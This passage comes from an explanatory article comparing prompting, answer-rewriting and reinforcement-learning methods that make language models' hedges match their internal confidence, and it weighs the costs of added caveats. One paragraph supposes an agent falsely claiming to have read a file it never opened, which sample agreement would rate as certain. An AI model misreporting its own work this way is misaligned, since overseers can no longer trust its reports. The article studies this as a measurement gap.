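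The uniform hedge could warn someone who expected 90% of the answers to be right, but so could a single notice at the top of the page. Selective hedges have a drawback too, because they may lead readers to doubt correct answers, which make up 16 of the 40 hedged answers in the example.

#### How MetaFaith writes its instructions

In *MetaFaith*, the researchers also use a master prompt to have one language model write more elaborate instructions for another. These instructions draw on metacognition, which in people means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. They tell the second model to reflect on its confidence and express any doubt in its answer. The researchers put the instructions in the system prompt, and one set can serve for every type of question.

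To measure the improvement, the researchers used the faithfulness formula from Yona, Aharoni and Geva, but estimated internal confidence a little differently. For each claim, a judge decided whether each of 20 further answers supported it:

internal confidence = 1 − (answers without support + half of the unclear cases) / 20

If 12 answers support a claim, six don't and two are unclear, the internal confidence is 1 − (6 + 1) / 20 = 0.65. Yona, Aharoni and Geva counted only contradictions. Under the new method, an answer that leaves out a detail may count against that detail, which could make a model look unsure of minor points in long answers.

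The researchers also changed how the judge scores decisiveness. On 300 answers with an added hedge, the new scores correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of the hedges, compared with 0.21 for the setup that Yona, Aharoni and Geva used. Faithfulness scores from the two setups may therefore not be comparable.

MetaFaith improved faithfulness by up to 61%. If that is relative to a starting score of about 0.5, which was typical for models without special instructions, the new score would be about 0.8. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers in 83% of comparisons with answers from a prompt that simply asked for uncertainty.

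The method has a drawback that these figures don't measure. Metacognitive prompting lowers accuracy and works only if the model follows instructions well, according to Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their criticism carries some weight because all five researchers also worked on *MetaFaith*.

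Users get the more faithful wording only if someone adds the instructions. A company could add them to its chatbot's system prompt for all users. In January 2026, OpenAI updated a system prompt to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Developers who use the API with an empty system prompt would still get the old tone.

### Editing the answer afterwards

The pipeline in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its answers. It first estimates how confident the original answer is, using token probabilities, agreement across samples or LLM judges' ratings of the wording.

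The estimate is a spread of plausible values instead of one number because readers interpret the same sentence differently. Its mean represents a typical reader's impression, and the spread is narrower when readers agree more closely.

The pipeline then corrects the mean, using earlier answers that researchers have marked right or wrong:

corrected mean = σ(w × logit(mean) + b)

Here logit(m) is the logarithm of m / (1 − m), and σ converts the result back into a probability. The values of w and b come from the marked answers. For example, if w is 1 and b is −1.35, a mean of 0.90 becomes 0.70. The concentration stays the same because the marked answers don't show how closely readers should agree.

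The pipeline chooses words for the corrected confidence from a list of hedges. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash suggested the phrases, and another model used each one in statements that nobody can verify, so that the LLM judges' knowledge wouldn't affect their ratings. The judges scored how confident each statement sounded, which gave each phrase a mean score and a spread.

The pipeline picks out phrases whose mean score is close to the target and ranks them by how well their full spread of scores matches it. Suppose the target is 0.70 with close agreement. If two phrases both average 0.70, but the first has scores from 0.4 to 0.95 and the second has scores from 0.6 to 0.8, the second is the better match. Finally, a language model works the chosen phrases into the answer.

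This is a more careful way to choose hedges than giving "probably" a fixed percentage. But the spread comes from language models, which may agree with one another more, or less, than human readers do. Scoring only English phrases this way also misses the differences between languages that Terranova and colleagues found.

The correction also can't add information about which answers are right. As long as w is positive, it keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. If the first estimate comes from the wording and nearly all the answers are plain statements, those answers will start near 0.9 and end up with similar hedges, as in the second row of the table above. Agreement across samples would usually be a better starting point for them, but measuring it requires the model to answer every question several times.

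The correction reportedly improved faithfulness by up to 66% and calibration by up to 58% in tests on five open models and three benchmarks. Both figures are for the same kind of questions that the researchers used to fit it. Liu, Zong and colleagues' results on phrases and error rates suggest that it may work less well on other kinds of questions.

"Faithfulness" also has a different meaning here. It measures how much a reader would have to revise their belief on learning whether the answer was right, so it depends on correctness and not on internal confidence:

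faithfulness divergence = concentration × change in belief on learning the truth

Lower scores are better on this measure, and all else being equal, a wrong answer scores better when its wording is ambiguous, which may not help the reader. Confident wrong answers averaged 2.93 when the judges' scores agreed closely and 0.49 when they varied widely, though part of the difference arose because the second group also sounded less confident (0.66 compared with 0.81).

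Users would see the edited tone only if a company ran every answer through the pipeline, which would add at least one model call per answer. The company would also have to check that the editor changes only the certainty. Belem and colleagues found that models often change the meaning of research findings even when they only paraphrase them.

### Training for faithful confidence

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model's confidence scores more faithful, then had a second model turn the scores into words.

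Liu and colleagues first selected the training questions. The model answered a large set of questions, hedging where it was uncertain, and rated from 0 to 100 how well its wording matched its internal confidence. The researchers chose equal numbers of questions with the highest and lowest ratings because they expected the model to learn different things from each group.

During training, the model writes several answers to each question and attaches a confidence score to every sentence. The estimate of the model's internal confidence in a sentence is higher when the other answers consistently support it. An answer earns rewards for scores close to these estimates, and for being correct, well calibrated and in the right format. Training then makes answers more likely if their total reward is above the average for that question.

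This faithfulness reward creates no incentive to raise all scores, unlike the reward models described earlier, which favored high stated confidence even in wrong answers.

The new element, which gives the method its name, is a reward for accurate self-assessment. The model predicts what share of its sentences have a faithful score, meaning one within a set margin of its internal confidence. The accuracy of that prediction is:

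Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer's faithfulness reward is above the group's average, the training multiplies the excess by 1 + Z. Answers at or below the average get no such adjustment.

Suppose an answer's faithfulness reward is 0.20 above average, and three of its four sentences have faithful scores. If the model correctly predicts 75%, Z is 1 and the excess doubles to 0.40. If it predicts 25%, Z is 0.75 and the excess becomes 0.35. So even a very bad prediction leaves the excess only 0.05 lower than a correct one would, while every answer with above-average faithfulness gets extra weight. Some of the benefit could come from this extra weight rather than from self-assessment. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare the method with training that always uses the same multiplier.

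Liu and colleagues report results up to 63% better than with standard reinforcement learning, though the typical gain was smaller. They trained on one dataset, but faithfulness improved across ten tasks. The models also kept their accuracy, an advantage over metacognitive prompting.

#### From numbers to words

The second stage resembles the rewriting pipeline. A language model edits the answer, using candidate hedges for each sentence's score and details such as the intended audience. Liu and colleagues kept this stage separate because reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat a few phrases, and the usual measures of faithfulness don't penalize repetition. A company can also change the style for a new audience without retraining the model.

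Human judges preferred the resulting text to the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average, based on how varied, natural, helpful and suitable the expressions of uncertainty were. That is a good result for the wording, but the comparisons didn't measure whether people made better decisions.

The trained model's scores are more faithful even without instructions from the user, but ordinary chatbot answers don't include a score for each sentence. A company would have to deploy both the trained model and the editor to change the tone users see. It is unclear whether the training alone would make the model hedge more when nobody asks for scores.

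#### What agreement across samples misses

MetaFaith and the reinforcement learning method both estimate internal confidence from repeated answers, so neither can catch an "honest mistake" that the model repeats every time. This matters even more for competence claims. If an agent claimed in all 20 samples to have read a file it never opened, the measure would rate the claim as certain, even though the agent's action log would disprove it. Making a model's wording match its internal confidence could therefore leave false reports of finished work uncorrected.

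### What added hedges cost

Every hedge makes an answer longer, and many add nothing. Most of the qualifications that GPT-6 Astra and two other models added to research papers were redundant. The extra length may also make readers trust an answer more, when a hedge is meant to make them more cautious. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trusted longer explanations more, whether or not they were right. Those explanations were longer because they gave more reasons, though, so the effect may not apply to caveats.

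Hedges can also lose their meaning if they are very common, as Rathi and colleagues suggested for Japanese. If a chatbot begins every answer with "I think", its users might ignore the phrase when it matters.

Many users seem to dislike caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and attributed the change to user feedback. OpenAI gave no figures, and people who complain about unnecessary caveats may still want the necessary ones. The update also targeted overly declarative phrasing, so it wasn't simply a move towards confidence. Still, a company that adds warnings risks annoying its users immediately, and they may never notice the errors the warnings help them avoid.

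The high win rates for MetaFaith and the reinforcement learning method don't show that people prefer a hedged answer to a plain one. MetaFaith's baseline was a simple request for uncertainty, and the judges in the reinforcement learning study were comparing ways of expressing uncertainty. In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters slightly favored plain statements.

People also interpret every form of hedge in different ways. OpenAI prefers everyday phrases, which avoid false precision but leave readers to guess what "I believe" means. Percentages look clearer, but Warren and colleagues found in interviews that people interpret those differently too. Giving the reason for the doubt, such as "if my information is up to date", avoids part of this problem because it tells the reader what to check.

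A hedge is most likely to be worth including when the reader can act on it. OpenAI gives the example of an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a standard procedure computes from any text. The hash of "hello" appears widely on the web, so a model can state it without hedging, and OpenAI considers adding "If I remember correctly" a minor flaw. The model is unlikely to have memorized the hash of "gremlin", so it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a program to compute it.
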